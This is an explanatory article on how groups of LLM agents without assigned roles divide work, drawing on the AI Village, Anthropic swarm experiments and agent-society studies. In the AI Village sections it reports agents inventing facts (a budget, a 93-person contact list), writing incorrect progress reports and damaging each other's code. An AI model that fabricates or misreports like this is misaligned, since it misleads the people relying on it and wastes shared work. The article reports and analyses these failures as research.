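# How groups of AI agents divide work, and fail to, when no one assigns roles

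## What is a group of agents without assigned roles, and what must it work out for itself?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as editing a file or opening a web page, and receives their results. Developers increasingly run several agents in parallel on one job. Often a person or a controlling program decides beforehand what each agent will do. In other cases the agents receive only a shared goal and have to divide the work among themselves. Such groups sometimes divide it sensibly. They also write the same code twice, overwrite each other's files, hold long planning discussions that produce nothing, and leave obvious faults for someone else to fix.

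### The agent, its harness and the shared workspace

A widely used definition, from Willison's *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), is that a language-model agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any action that the software around the model, called the harness, can carry out for it, such as a web search or a terminal command. The model itself produces only text, and the harness supplies the tools, memory, messages and stopping rules. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness.

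Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes one such harness, used in a public experiment that has run since April 2025. The model receives a prompt with a description of its situation, its own notes and the latest chat messages, and responds by choosing a tool. A server carries out the choice, takes a screenshot and sends a new prompt. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, the harness encourages the agent every 40 actions to write down what to keep, and the agent then continues from those notes. Two agents running on the same model may therefore have different information about their current job, because each has only what its own prompt contains.

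For example, someone might start four agents, all on the same model and each with its own computer, and give them a single instruction to build a website where a bakery can take orders. The agents keep their code in one repository, a store of files with a record of every change. This repository is their shared workspace, a term that covers files, code, forums or game worlds that all agents in a group can read and change. They also have a group chat as their message channel. Some channels are simpler. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents either a shared file for updates or a simple message store. Agents can also coordinate without messages by reading each other's changes in the workspace, much as a programmer guesses a colleague's plans from recent edits.

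The four agents form an unassigned group, which means they share a goal but have no fixed roles, manager or division of tasks set in advance. If the person had told one agent to design, another to program and the others to test, the group would have had assigned roles, which are duties that a person or program gives each agent before work starts. Many arrangements fall between the two, and van Duijn and colleagues note that even role-based systems regularly show behavior that nobody designed.

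*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent system by its agents, the environment they share, the links along which they can communicate, and a policy for directing the work. The bakery group has the first three but has to supply the policy itself.

### What the group has to settle

Organization theorists drew up lists of what a group must settle long before language models existed. Puranam, Alexy and Reitzig (2014), in *What's "New" About New Forms of Organizing?*, argue that every organization has to split its goal into tasks, allocate the tasks to members, reward the members for their effort, and give them the information they need to do their part and fit it to the rest. Rewards presumably matter less for four copies of one model with one instruction than for employees with aims of their own. The other problems carry over. For the bakery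 site, with checking and stopping as items of their own, the list comes out like this:

| What the agents must settle | In the bakery example | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks exist | Someone notices that an order form needs a database behind it | Necessary work appears on nobody's list, or the group keeps refining the list and never builds |
| Who takes each task | One agent writes the menu page and the other three know it | Two agents write the page, or none does |
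| How the parts fit | The form sends the fields that the database expects | Each part works alone and the site fails |
| Who checks the whole | One agent places a test order from first page to last | A fault that any of the four could fix stays in place |
| When to stop | The agents agree on what counts as finished | Work ends too early, or discussion goes on after the site is ready |

Agreement on all five items is no guarantee of a good site, since the four agents may agree on a bad plan.

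In a conventional firm, someone with formal authority settles most of this. Malone and Crowston (1991), in *Toward an Interdisciplinary Theory of Coordination*, list the usual mechanisms: rules that govern each activity, direct supervision, and mutual adjustment, in which each actor keeps adapting to the others. A group without assigned roles starts with only mutual adjustment, though its agents may later write rules or pick a leader.

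Mutual adjustment is in one respect harder for copies of one model than for people. People bring different habits to a job, which helps keep them from all making the same choice, but identical agents in identical situations tend to make the same first move. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents came online at the same moment and 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for the branch of the repository they meant to work in. Some harnesses offer locks, which break such ties by reserving a task or file for one agent.

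Adjustment also takes messages, and the number of possible conversations grows faster than the group. A group of n agents has n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for the four bakery agents, 28 for eight agents and 496 for thirty-two. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) use this formula as an upper limit, since most pairs never need to talk. They also had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications and counted the tokens used, which are the word fragments that models read and write. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, but total tokens rose with every increase in team size. These agents had fixed roles, and token counts don't measure the quality of the applications, so the result is not a reason to recommend eight agents for a group without assigned roles.

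On checking, the multi-agent survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how a local error, such as an invented fact or a wrong tool call, can pass from agent to agent over successive rounds until its origin is hard to find. If one bakery agent reports in the chat that the payment page works when it does not, the other three may build on that report, and only a test of the whole site would reveal the error.

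### Independent and interdependent tasks

How much this matters depends on the job. Malone and Crowston define coordination, in its narrow sense, as managing the interdependencies between activities, and conclude that without interdependence there is nothing to coordinate. Following the organization theorist James Thompson, they distinguish activities that only draw on or add to a common pool, activities that must wait for others to finish, and activities that each need something from the other. Four agents that look for bugs in four separate programs only add to a pool, so if one finds nothing, the others' findings still stand. The agents that build the bakery's order form and its database need each other's decisions throughout.

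Anthropic's researchers tried both sorts of job. For the independent job, they gave 45 agents the same prompt, a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The group using the model Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws over 27 million tokens. Agents that worked separately on pre-assigned parts of the code found 21 over 6.5 million. About half of the group's flaws lay outside the core directories to which the separate agents were confined, and within those directories the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw, so the gap overstates the gain from working together. The group's advantage was its freedom to choose where to look, and it used that freedom well, since only 12 flaws turned up under both methods.

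For the interdependent job, swarms of agents spent 12 hours building an online fantasy game in one repository. The games were bad, which Anthropic attributes partly to the models' poor taste in games. The experiment compared swarms only with other swarms, so it can't show how a single agent would have done. Pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone must merge into the shared code before they take effect, give a more direct sign of trouble. The share that got merged fell as the swarms grew from 10 to 80 agents, and it fell steeply for the older models.

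Within a single program, tasks can still be more or less entangled. Mediratta and colleagues separate three cases:

- Non-interacting requirements touch different parts of the code. One agent updates a version number while another sets a limit on a cache.
- Complementary requirements must agree on an interface. One agent writes a lookup function that returns a list, and another writes code that expects a dictionary. The two changes merge without complaint and the program fails.
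- Contradictory requirements compete for the same piece of code. Two agents each add an option to a command and give it the same position among the command's arguments. A joint solution exists, with a separate parameter for each option, but simply combining the two changes does not produce it.

Structure also matters outside programming. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of group across 260 configurations, holding tools, prompts and computing budget equal. The kind closest to a group without assigned roles was the "decentralized" one, in which every agent can message every other and no agent is in charge. On financial analysis, where agents can research different sources at the same time, decentralized groups scored 74.5% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the results of earlier ones, they scored 41.5%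 lower. Records of the planning runs suggest that groups do worse there because they divide work that doesn't need dividing. A single agent that had to craft a wall looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A team with a coordinator split the same job into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

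### What observation shows and what needs a comparison

The evidence on such groups comes from four settings. In shared-computer experiments, agents with ordinary software and internet access pursue open-ended goals for days or weeks. In game worlds, agents gather resources in a simulated environment where researchers can count every move. In shared codebases, agents change the same software, and tests show whether it still works. In controlled team tasks, experimenters run small groups through the same short problems many times, varying one condition.

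Watching a group over weeks can reveal behavior that nobody thought to test for, and it establishes that the behavior can happen. Van Duijn and colleagues liken the study of open-ended agent groups to ethnography. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* calls that project "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment", partly because it ran a single copy of each model with a single accumulated memory. If an agent there keeps blaming its software for its own misclicks, the cause may be the model or an unlucky note it wrote to itself weeks earlier. Labeling a behavior doesn't identify its cause either. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of a simulated world, the tag "specialization" marks an agent that takes up the same role or task repeatedly, but the agent might have done so by chance, or without the others around it.

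Testing whether a factor causes an outcome requires a second run that differs only in that factor. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) compares runs of a simulated society in which agents had either identical or complementary skills. A stable division of labor formed in both conditions, but it formed faster with complementary skills, so different skills sped it up but were not necessary. Controlling the setup can also limit what a study shows. Mediratta and colleagues give each of their two agents a separate requirement, which removes the problem of dividing the work and leaves only the problem of fitting it together. Their results are therefore informative about the third row of the table above, but not the second.

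### Why a group needs a single agent for comparison

Even if the four bakery agents deliver a working site, judging whether they cooperated well requires giving the same instruction to one agent working alone. That agent's result is the single-agent baseline.

*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) shows that a group's score can be misleading without a comparison to how each agent does alone. The study trained pairs of agents on Overcooked, a game in which players prepare and deliver dishes. In one kitchen layout the pair scored well, but the two agents still made 4 and 2 deliveries when each worked alone, so each had learned the whole job and the pair's score reflected little or no coordination. In a layout that forces the players to pass items to each other, a trained pair averaged about 7.6 deliveries and each agent alone made none, so only the second layout's score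 measures teamwork.

The baseline also shows whether a group failed from lack of skill or lack of coordination. When a single agent using Claude Opus 4.8 received both of Mediratta and colleagues' contradictory requirements, it satisfied them in 62% of cases. Two agents working in parallel, each with one requirement and unaware of the other, did so in 16%. For complementary requirements, the figures were 86% and 57%. So the model could often do the work alone, but did much worse when the work was split between two agents. *CooperBench* (2026), an earlier test with 652 programming tasks, found a drop of similar size. Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of tasks, around 50% less than one agent that built both features. Tekofsky reports that in the AI Village, a few trials with one agent on a group goal typically went about as well as the whole group's attempt.

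A fair baseline needs equal resources as well as the same task. If K agents talk for T rounds, they make roughly K × T calls to a model, and a single agent that answers once makes one. Extra attempts improve results even when nobody communicates. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, therefore splits a group's apparent gain in two:

group − one attempt = (group − best result without communication) + (best result without communication − one attempt)

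Here "best result without communication" means the best that separate attempts could achieve on the group's budget. Only the first bracket measures what the agents gained by working together. In one set of question-answering tests, five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single attempt and 74.7% for a plain majority vote among five separate answers. Across nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a group beat a single attempt. In 53 of them, the group had no advantage over repeated sampling.

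Other work has found similar results. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and groups equal budgets of reasoning tokens to answer questions that require several linked facts. The single agents matched or beat the groups. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) tested a team of planner, executor and critic, which only tied with one agent even when the team had two to three times the computing budget.

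There is a theoretical reason to expect this on pure reasoning questions. If every agent starts from the same evidence, their messages can help them use that evidence but cannot add information about the answer. The argument no longer applies once agents act on the world, because they can then gather different evidence. One bakery agent may have read the error log while another was testing the form on a phone, so each has something to tell the other. Tran and Kiela also expect groups to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long context, which plausibly happens in a large software project.

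A single agent is not always a real alternative. Mediratta and colleagues call their single agent an "oracle" because in a large company the requests come from many people at once and nobody gathers them into one prompt. A group may also be worth the extra tokens if it finishes sooner. In such cases, the single-agent baseline measures how much is lost by dividing the work.

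## What did agents in the AI Village do with a shared goal and no roles?

Since April 2025, the AI Village has given groups of AI agents real-world goals without assigning roles, which makes it one of the longest records of how such groups divide work. AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do, runs the project. It is based on a proposal by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo to give each of 100 agents its own computer and goal, and to stream the whole process. AI Digest started with four agents and one shared goal.

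### Set-up and growth

Every agent has its own Linux computer with internet access and a Google account, and all the agents share a group chat. The organizers announce a goal in the chat and repeat it in each agent's prompt, but they don't say who should do what. According to the AI Village's FAQ, they send one to four steering messages in a typical week, for instance when the agents have misread the goal. In 2025 most goals lasted between one and four weeks, though the first two lasted about five. By mid-2026 the organizers usually set a new goal every Monday.

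Each agent carries its notes from one goal to the next in a memory file, which it has to condense when the file grows too long. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account of the Village, Kozobarich found that agents often keep a conclusion but drop the doubts attached to it when they condense the file.

The group has grown almost sevenfold. The figures for 2025 come from Tekofsky, and those for 2026 from the AI Village organizers and Kozobarich:

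| Period | Agents | Hours per weekday | Could the public write in the chat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| July–September 2025 | 7 | 3 | No, after a change that summer |
| October–December 2025 | 10 | 4–5 | No |
| August 2026 | 27, plus 11 in a side Village | 8 | Only in the side Village |

By November 2026, AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* page advertised grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for people who analyze the Village's data.

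The organizers add new leading models as they come out and rarely remove old ones. They retired Grok 4, which couldn't use the tools, and OpenAI's o3, which had spread false information for months. By mid-2026 they usually split the chat into two rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading developer and one for the rest, so the group working on a given goal is often much smaller than 27.

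Nearly every agent in the Village runs on a different model, so the agents avoid some of the trouble that identical agents have in making different first moves. Differences in the models' abilities also force some agents to work differently from the start. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, can't process images, so it works through typed commands and sometimes asks another agent to operate a graphical program.

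### The 2025 fundraiser

The first goal ran from 2 April to 9 May 2025. Four agents had to choose a charity together and raise as much money for it as they could. They picked Helen Keller International on the first day and also raised money for the Malaria Consortium.

The agents divided work most clearly on social media. Tekofsky recounts in *Season 1 Recap* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a Twitter account and OpenAI's o1 took Reddit. Some Reddit forums require users to build up standing before they may post, so o1 began by writing comments, but Reddit suspended it for being a bot. The organizers then replaced o1 with o3, which also concentrated on a single task, making images for the campaign. Only the Twitter account became a working social media campaign.

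The agents divided other work less well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally attempted the same things as the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it failed to set up a donation page while 3.7 Sonnet succeeded. Several agents tracked the same donations. GPT-4o kept pausing itself for reasons the organizers never worked out, and its replacement, GPT-4.1, took on jobs such as opening a Twitter account and then abandoned them. GPT-4.1 also wrote incorrect reports on what the other agents were doing, which was a serious problem because the agents could only divide work by keeping track of one another. The organizers eventually told GPT-4.1 to go to sleep.

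All the agents spent much of their time on documents and progress trackers until the organizers urged them to do something else. The same habit later turned a scavenger hunt into an unworkable global project. The agents also didn't discover until day 35 that each of them had a separate computer.

The campaign raised $1,984, of which $1,481 went to Helen Keller International and $503 to the Malaria Consortium. The agents did divide the work, but Tekofsky credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet with most of the money raised. That agent set up the first donation page, ran the Twitter account, hosted a question-and-answer session, sent out a press release and wrote a post for a forum on effective giving.

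People in the chat both helped and distracted the agents. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted a thank-you email to donors and made up an address to send it to, a human had to point out that the address didn't exist and debugging wouldn't help. Other visitors asked the agents to program a video game, watch cat videos or teach math in Spanish, and the agents often agreed.

### The 2025 event

The agents had helped choose their next goal, which was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They divided the work within hours. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, GPT-4.1 wrote the story, called *Resonance*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned it into slides, Gemini 2.5 Pro made the art, and o3 looked for a venue. Each agent had a different, necessary task, so a manager could hardly have divided the work better at the start.

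The venue search went badly. In 26 days o3 sent one email to a venue, and it worked from a budget it had made up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent three emails, and Claude Opus 4, which joined in the second week, sent four. One venue cost $7,500, which the agents didn't have. The organizers suspect the search would have gone much better with one of the Claude models in charge, but it remained o3's main task. The organizers eventually told the agents to stop looking and pick a park, and o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco.

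Gemini did its part by making pictures that the organizers liked far better than the ones in the final slides, but it failed to get them into the slides. It first pasted an image into the chat as a long string of text, which the chat cut off. It then emailed one picture to all the agents, who ignored it, and gave up. The division of tasks was fine in this case, but the group had no reliable way to combine the parts.

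Late in the project, two agents sometimes worked on the same task at once. When the event needed someone to lead it on site, Claude Opus 4 emailed two people who had registered, and both agreed. Meanwhile, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had asked on Twitter and found Larissa Schiavo, who took the job. On the day of the event, Gemini and Claude Opus 4 both looked up attendance forecasts and set out to check the weather.

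Humans helped with several tasks the agents could not manage alone. The agents could not speak on the phone to ask a library about a room, so a user in the chat offered to call, then noticed that the library took bookings online. The agents also kept sharing cut-off registration links that did not work until users taught them to paste the link, according to AI Digest's day-by-day log, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), which Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarized and which may contain errors. The organizers supplied someone to stream the event.

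Schiavo recalls in *PRIMARY HOPE* that only Claude 3.7 Sonnet emailed her, while o3 insisted that it could phone her or go to the park and read the story itself. She brought a laptop and a satellite internet connection. During the reading, the audience voted for a branch of the story that made no sense, so she reported the problem in the chat and the agents fixed the slides while people waited. The organizers counted 23 attendees.

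### A contact list that never existed

The Village agents spent about a sixth of their time on the event goal searching for a mailing list that did not exist. The search began when o3 mentioned a list of 93 people and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Claude took this as an instruction to create a file with a matching name, which was empty. All four agents then spent four days in a row trying to recover the supposedly lost contents. At two hours a day, this adds up to the eight hours or more that Tekofsky reports for each agent.

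Several people repeatedly told the agents that the list had never existed, but the agents kept searching for it. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the organizers' help desk. An organizer explained that one agent had invented the sign-ups and that all the agents had then written the claim into their memories. According to the log, eight people had registered through the actual form, but the agents thought they had no confirmed guests until Claude Opus 4 checked the form two days before the event.

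Tekofsky blames the spread of the belief on sycophantic agreement, a tendency to go along with whatever others say. The memory files probably also helped the belief spread. Once an agent had noted the list as a fact, the note appeared in every later prompt. Nothing in it showed that o3 was the only source, so four matching memories looked like four separate pieces of evidence.

A single agent can also invent a contact list, so the error itself isn't evidence against working in groups. But colleagues are useful partly because they can catch mistakes, and here the other three agents joined the search without checking the claim, so the false list took up four agents' time. It is also unclear why this claim spread among the agents when Gemini's pictures, which were real and useful, did not. The organizers say they are still trying to find out what determines whether information enters the agents'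 collective memory.

### The game contest

The agents' readiness to follow each other had a better outcome in August 2025, when seven agents spent a week competing to complete as many online games as possible. AI Village's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* reports that they won no games, although according to the log, AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 finished a round of Mahjongg Solitaire.

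Even so, the agents announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others switched to those games. Tekofsky reports that the copiers reached higher totals than they would have reached alone. To check this, the organizers reran the contest without letting the agents share information in the chat, and each agent stuck with whatever game it had landed on first. This was the closest the Village came to a controlled comparison in its first year, but Tekofsky gives no scores, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The copying also meant that the original contest no longer measured what each model could do by itself.

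Following others helped here but hurt in the search for the list. One plausible reason is that an agent that copies another's choice of game soon sees whether it is making progress, while an agent that fails to find a file can always look in one more folder. The games were also independent of each other, so two agents could both score by finishing the same one, whereas a second donation page for the same charity adds little to the first.

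### The same goals a year later

In April 2026, a group of newer models marked the Village's first anniversary by raising $510 for Doctors Without Borders, about a quarter of the 2025 total. The donor numbers below come from the agents' last-day appeal in 2025, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, and from AI Digest's log of the 2026 campaign, *#rest Collaboration Showcase*.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
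| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Target | $7,000 | $5,000 |
| Donors | At most 26 | 17 |
| Average per donor | At least $76 | $30 |
| Could the public write in the chat? | Yes | No |
| Contact with strangers | Few restrictions | Only with the organizers' approval, for most of the campaign |

Most of the fall therefore came from smaller gifts, and with so few donors a handful of generous ones could have changed either total.

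AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes the drop in donations mainly to the audience. In 2025 most of the money came from people who were following the agents, and fewer people followed them in 2026. Viewers could no longer join the chat, and a fundraiser run by AI had lost some of its novelty. The newer agents produced more and better material, including several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, but they aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. On one blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments, and presumably very few donors read them.

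The agents may still be to blame for some of the lost money. Kozobarich observed that they worried that people wouldn't trust a campaign run by AI, so they put more effort into ways to verify the donation links than into reaching donors. The rules on contacting strangers made outreach harder, but she thinks the agents neglected even the outreach the rules allowed.

The agents also worked toward the wrong target for a time. They believed the 2025 campaign had raised $232, a figure they had taken from only one donation page. In a post titled *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!*, gemini-3-1-pro celebrated passing it by $3. After an organizer gave them the real total, they raised their target at once. They corrected course much faster here than in the search for the contact list, but this is a single case, and an easier one because nobody had to give up a search.

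The models, the audience, the chat, the rules and the charity all changed between the two campaigns, so the lower total doesn't establish that the newer models were worse at raising money. It is even weaker evidence about whether they divided the work better.

The second event, in June 2026, is more informative on that point. Four agents from the room for leading models organized an evening in San Francisco, with Schiavo now assigned to help them. She offered them two venues and they chose one the same day, whereas the 2025 group had searched for weeks. AI Digest's log, *Village Echoes* (2026), which is also an AI-written summary, describes agents claiming separate jobs on the day. Gemini 3.5 Flash took on cleaning up a message wall, GPT-5.5 prepared a backup script, and Claude Opus 4.8 stood by in case of faults. When Gemini was paused and couldn't remove some spam from the wall, an agent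 from the other room noticed and removed it.

When Schiavo asked for a one-page guide for her helpers, Claude and Gemini both took on the request. Claude wrote the guide, and Gemini immediately announced the same file. This duplication happened several times that day. Fifteen people attended the event, out of more than 70 who had registered.

In a late August 2026 review, the AI Village organizers wrote that agents routinely divide up tasks on their own, even in some contests where they are supposed to be rivals. The organizers also wrote that agents had damaged repositories or interfered with each other's code during every goal so far.

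### One agent against the whole Village

In trials where one agent pursued a Village goal alone, it typically did about as well as the whole group. This is consistent with the 2025 fundraiser, where one agent brought in most of the money. If the other agents contribute little and sometimes send the best one to look for a file that doesn't exist, removing them does little harm and may even help.

Judged on equal resources, a tie counts against the group, since several agents use several times as much computing as one does in the same number of hours. But Tekofsky mentions only "a few experiments" and doesn't report the goals or give numerical results. If the model that worked alone was the strongest in the Village, the comparison also partly measures the effect of adding weaker agents, and a group of only strong models might do better.

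With one copy of each model, observers of the Village also can't separate a model's habits from that copy's history, though the organizers did make an informal comparison by adding a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a different harness. Over four months, they noticed no major difference in competence between the two. This makes it less likely that the Village's own harness was limiting the agents, at least for that model.

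Accumulated memory is harder to rule out. According to the AI Village's FAQ, an agent sometimes drops its Twitter account from its notes and never tweets again. The agent has lost the record of its share of the work, but to someone watching the chat, it would look as if the agent had abandoned that share.

The early groups also changed partway through their work. The organizers replaced three of the four original agents with newer models during the 2025 fundraiser, and they and the public gave the agents advice during both 2025 goals. Nobody repeated the runs without the replacements or the advice. The agents of that period were also poor at operating ordinary websites. Gemini 2.5 Pro once spent most of two weeks failing to list a product for sale because it kept clicking in the wrong place. Some of the apparent coordination failures in 2025 were probably due to this kind of trouble using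 a computer, which better coordination would not have fixed.

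## Do agents take up different roles on their own?

The AI Village agents often ended up with different jobs, but nearly all of them ran on different models, so their division of labor may have come from differences between the models rather than from anything that happened in the group. Division of labor among copies of one model is harder to explain, because the copies have no built-in difference that would lead one to write code and another to test it. Biologists face a similar puzzle with ants and wasps, whose colonies divide work among very similar individuals with nobody in charge.

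### How similar workers become specialists

In the biologists' response-threshold model, each task has an urgency, s, which stands for something a worker can sense, such as how hungry the larvae are. Each worker has a threshold, θ, for each task, and takes up the task with probability

s² / (s² + θ²)

Suppose a task has an urgency of 2, and two workers have thresholds of 1 and 4. The worker with the low threshold takes the task with probability 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and the other with probability 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2. If the low-threshold worker is away, the urgency grows while the task goes undone, and once it reaches 4 the other worker takes the task half the time. The urgency falls again when someone does the work. The colony thus divides its labor and keeps workers in reserve, without any worker having to know what the others are doing.

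If the thresholds are equal, the division of work disappears. Two workers with a threshold of 2 each take a task of urgency 2 with probability 0.5. Even if one happens to do it three times in a row, both are still equally likely to do it the next time.

Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg (1998), in *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, showed how experience can turn such luck into lasting roles. In their version, a worker's threshold for a task falls at a rate ξ while it does the task and rises at a rate φ while it doesn't. A worker therefore becomes more willing to do a task if it spends more than φ/(ξ + φ) of its time on it. They simulated five identical workers and two tasks, with ξ = 10 and φ = 1, which put that share at 1/11, or about 9%. Small random differences in what the workers encountered led three to specialize in one task and two in the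 other. When thresholds rose too quickly while workers were away from a task, none of them specialized.

Experience alone can also produce a lasting division of labor among otherwise identical real ants, according to an experiment cited in *A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers* (Liang and Cai, 2026). But thresholds don't fully explain how ants divide work. In *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021) tracked 120 colonies of the same species, the clonal raider ant. The threshold model predicts that if two types of ant differ only in their thresholds, their behavior will diverge further when they live together. This happened with large and small ants, but ants of two different genotypes behaved more alike, and mixing old and young ants made no difference. To reproduce these results, the researchers had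 to let the model's ants differ in how efficiently they worked and its larvae in how much care they needed.

The threshold model applies only loosely to language-model agents. An agent's underlying language model normally doesn't change while it works, so experience can affect the agent only through the text in its prompt. A note such as "I run the Twitter account" may act like a lowered threshold, because the agent reads it before every decision. The Village agents that dropped their Twitter accounts from their notes would then have forgotten too quickly. Unlike the workers in the threshold model, agents can also read what others have claimed and choose something else. Anthropic's 45 bug-hunting agents, which all ran on one language model, had a forum where they could do this.

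### Measuring specialization

Ulrich and colleagues define division of labor as differences in what individuals do that are non-random and consistent over time. A good measure has to capture both properties.

One common measure is role entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of agents in each role. The entropy is 0 if all four agents from the bakery example are programmers, and 2 bits if each has a different role. But entropy describes the group at a single moment, so it would also be 2 bits if all four agents swapped roles every hour.

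Another approach is to compare two agents' mixes of actions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of their combined mix minus the average entropy of their separate mixes. It is 0 if both agents do the same things in the same proportions, and 1 bit if they have no actions in common. For example, if one agent spends 80% of its actions on coding and 20% on testing, and the other does the reverse, the combined mix has an entropy of 1 bit and each separate mix has 0.72 bits, so the divergence is 0.28 bits. To check whether differences between individuals last, Ulrich and colleagues ranked the ants in each colony by how far they roamed from the nest and tested whether the ranking held from one day to the next.

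Chance produces differences too, especially in short runs. If two identical agents each do ten jobs and flip a coin to choose coding or testing for each one, there is a 26% chance that one of them will do at least three more coding jobs than the other. Researchers can account for this by repeatedly shuffling the records of who did what and checking whether the real differences are larger than the shuffled ones.

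The wording of the prompt can also create or remove differences. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) took math-solving teams with roles such as planner and executor and deleted the role descriptions. The share of cases in which every agent gave its own final answer in the first round rose from at most 12% to at least 85% for all three models tested. Most of the change came from the planner, which had rarely answered before. The roles had not improved the first answer. Without them, the agents did not divide the work on their own, but the new prompt also asked every agent for its current best answer, which must account for some of the increase.

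Role names by themselves are weak evidence that agents have specialized. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), groups of eight agents came up with 5,006 different role names while an index of lasting specialization fell to zero. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026), researchers gave agents running on GPT-4o-mini various professional titles, and these agents scored no better than agents with no role. The study distinguishes a role that only names an identity from one that comes with a capability, such as a tool.

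### Project Sid

The best-known early claim that agents specialize on their own comes from *Project Sid* (2024), a paper by the AI company Altera. The company put groups of 30 agents into a village in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build. All the agents had the same personality, the same goal of surviving and creating an efficient village, and the same knowledge of where to find the farm, forest, minerals and other landmarks. Each run lasted 20 minutes.

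The agents were more elaborate than a model in a simple loop. Each ran several modules at once, including memory, speech, goal-setting and a social module that built profiles of the other agents' goals and intentions. Every 5 to 10 seconds, an agent used these profiles and its knowledge of the game to set a new social goal. After the run, GPT-4o read each agent's recent goals and labelled the agent with a role, such as farmer, miner, guard, engineer or blacksmith.

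Most agents kept the same role for much of the run, and the roles differed between agents. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the social module, the roles became more alike and no longer persisted. The roles also changed with the village's goal. Scouts and strategists appeared only in villages told to be martial, and curators and collectors only in artistic ones.

The agents' actions partly matched their roles. Farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, artists picked flowers, and guards and builders made fences. This makes it less likely that the roles were only names. But the researchers rescaled the action counts within each role and across roles, so an action that few agents performed can look as distinctive of a role as a common one. The roles were also open to interpretation. The researchers concede that GPT-4o could equally well have labeled one of their example engineers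 a farmer.

The comparison without the social module is the most useful part of the experiment because it suggests that identical agents need to know about each other to diverge. But GPT-4o inferred the roles from the agents' goals, which drew on the profiles, so removing the profiles also changed the text GPT-4o used. The agents' behavior may therefore have changed less than the role charts suggest. The experiment also measured only what the agents did, not whether this helped the village.

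The roles, such as farmer and blacksmith, were also what anyone would expect in a village. The researchers acknowledge that models trained on human writing can't show how a society would invent its institutions from nothing. But that training may help agents divide work, since a shared idea of what a village needs gives them a ready-made list of tasks.

### Later societies of agents

Several studies from 2026 followed agents for longer or controlled the conditions more tightly. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, 18 agents in a simulated society produced three kinds of goods over 30 rounds. In each round, the agents of a community discussed who should make what, but nobody enforced the proposals, and each agent then chose how to split its time. The study scored how settled the division of labor had become. The score leveled off at 0.972 when agents had identical skills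 and at 0.985 when their skills were complementary.

A kind of leadership also developed. The others most often adopted proposals from the agents that made the most of them, and how much an agent talked had no reliable effect of its own. This may not reflect much authority, since an agent that makes more proposals has more chances to have one adopted. The agents also weren't quite interchangeable, because the researchers had placed 12 of them in two family clans.

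Other researchers have had trouble getting agents to behave differently from one another. *TerraLingua* describes keeping behavior diverse as a recurring problem in simulated societies. Its designers gave each agent stable personality traits, so the resulting differences come partly from the designers.

*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) tested directly whether it matters that agents run on different models. The study put groups of agents into a chat to plan a project, usually a food delivery app. Each agent's instructions contained only its own name and the names of the others. Two language models then marked every message for five behaviors, such as leading, agreeing or going into technical detail, and a person checked a sample. The table gives the average similarity between the agents' profiles, where 1 means the same mix of behaviors and 0 means no overlap.

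| Group | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Different models, neutral names | 0.56 |
| Different models, real model names | 0.77 |
| Copies of one model | 0.85 |
| Different models, no instructions | 0.89 |

Copies of one model behaved far more alike than different models did, as expected from the threshold model. But without the two lines of instructions, the different models became about as similar as copies. They also became more alike when they knew each other's real names, because they all shifted toward technical talk. All the copies were of Llama 3.3 70B, so copies of another model might differ more.

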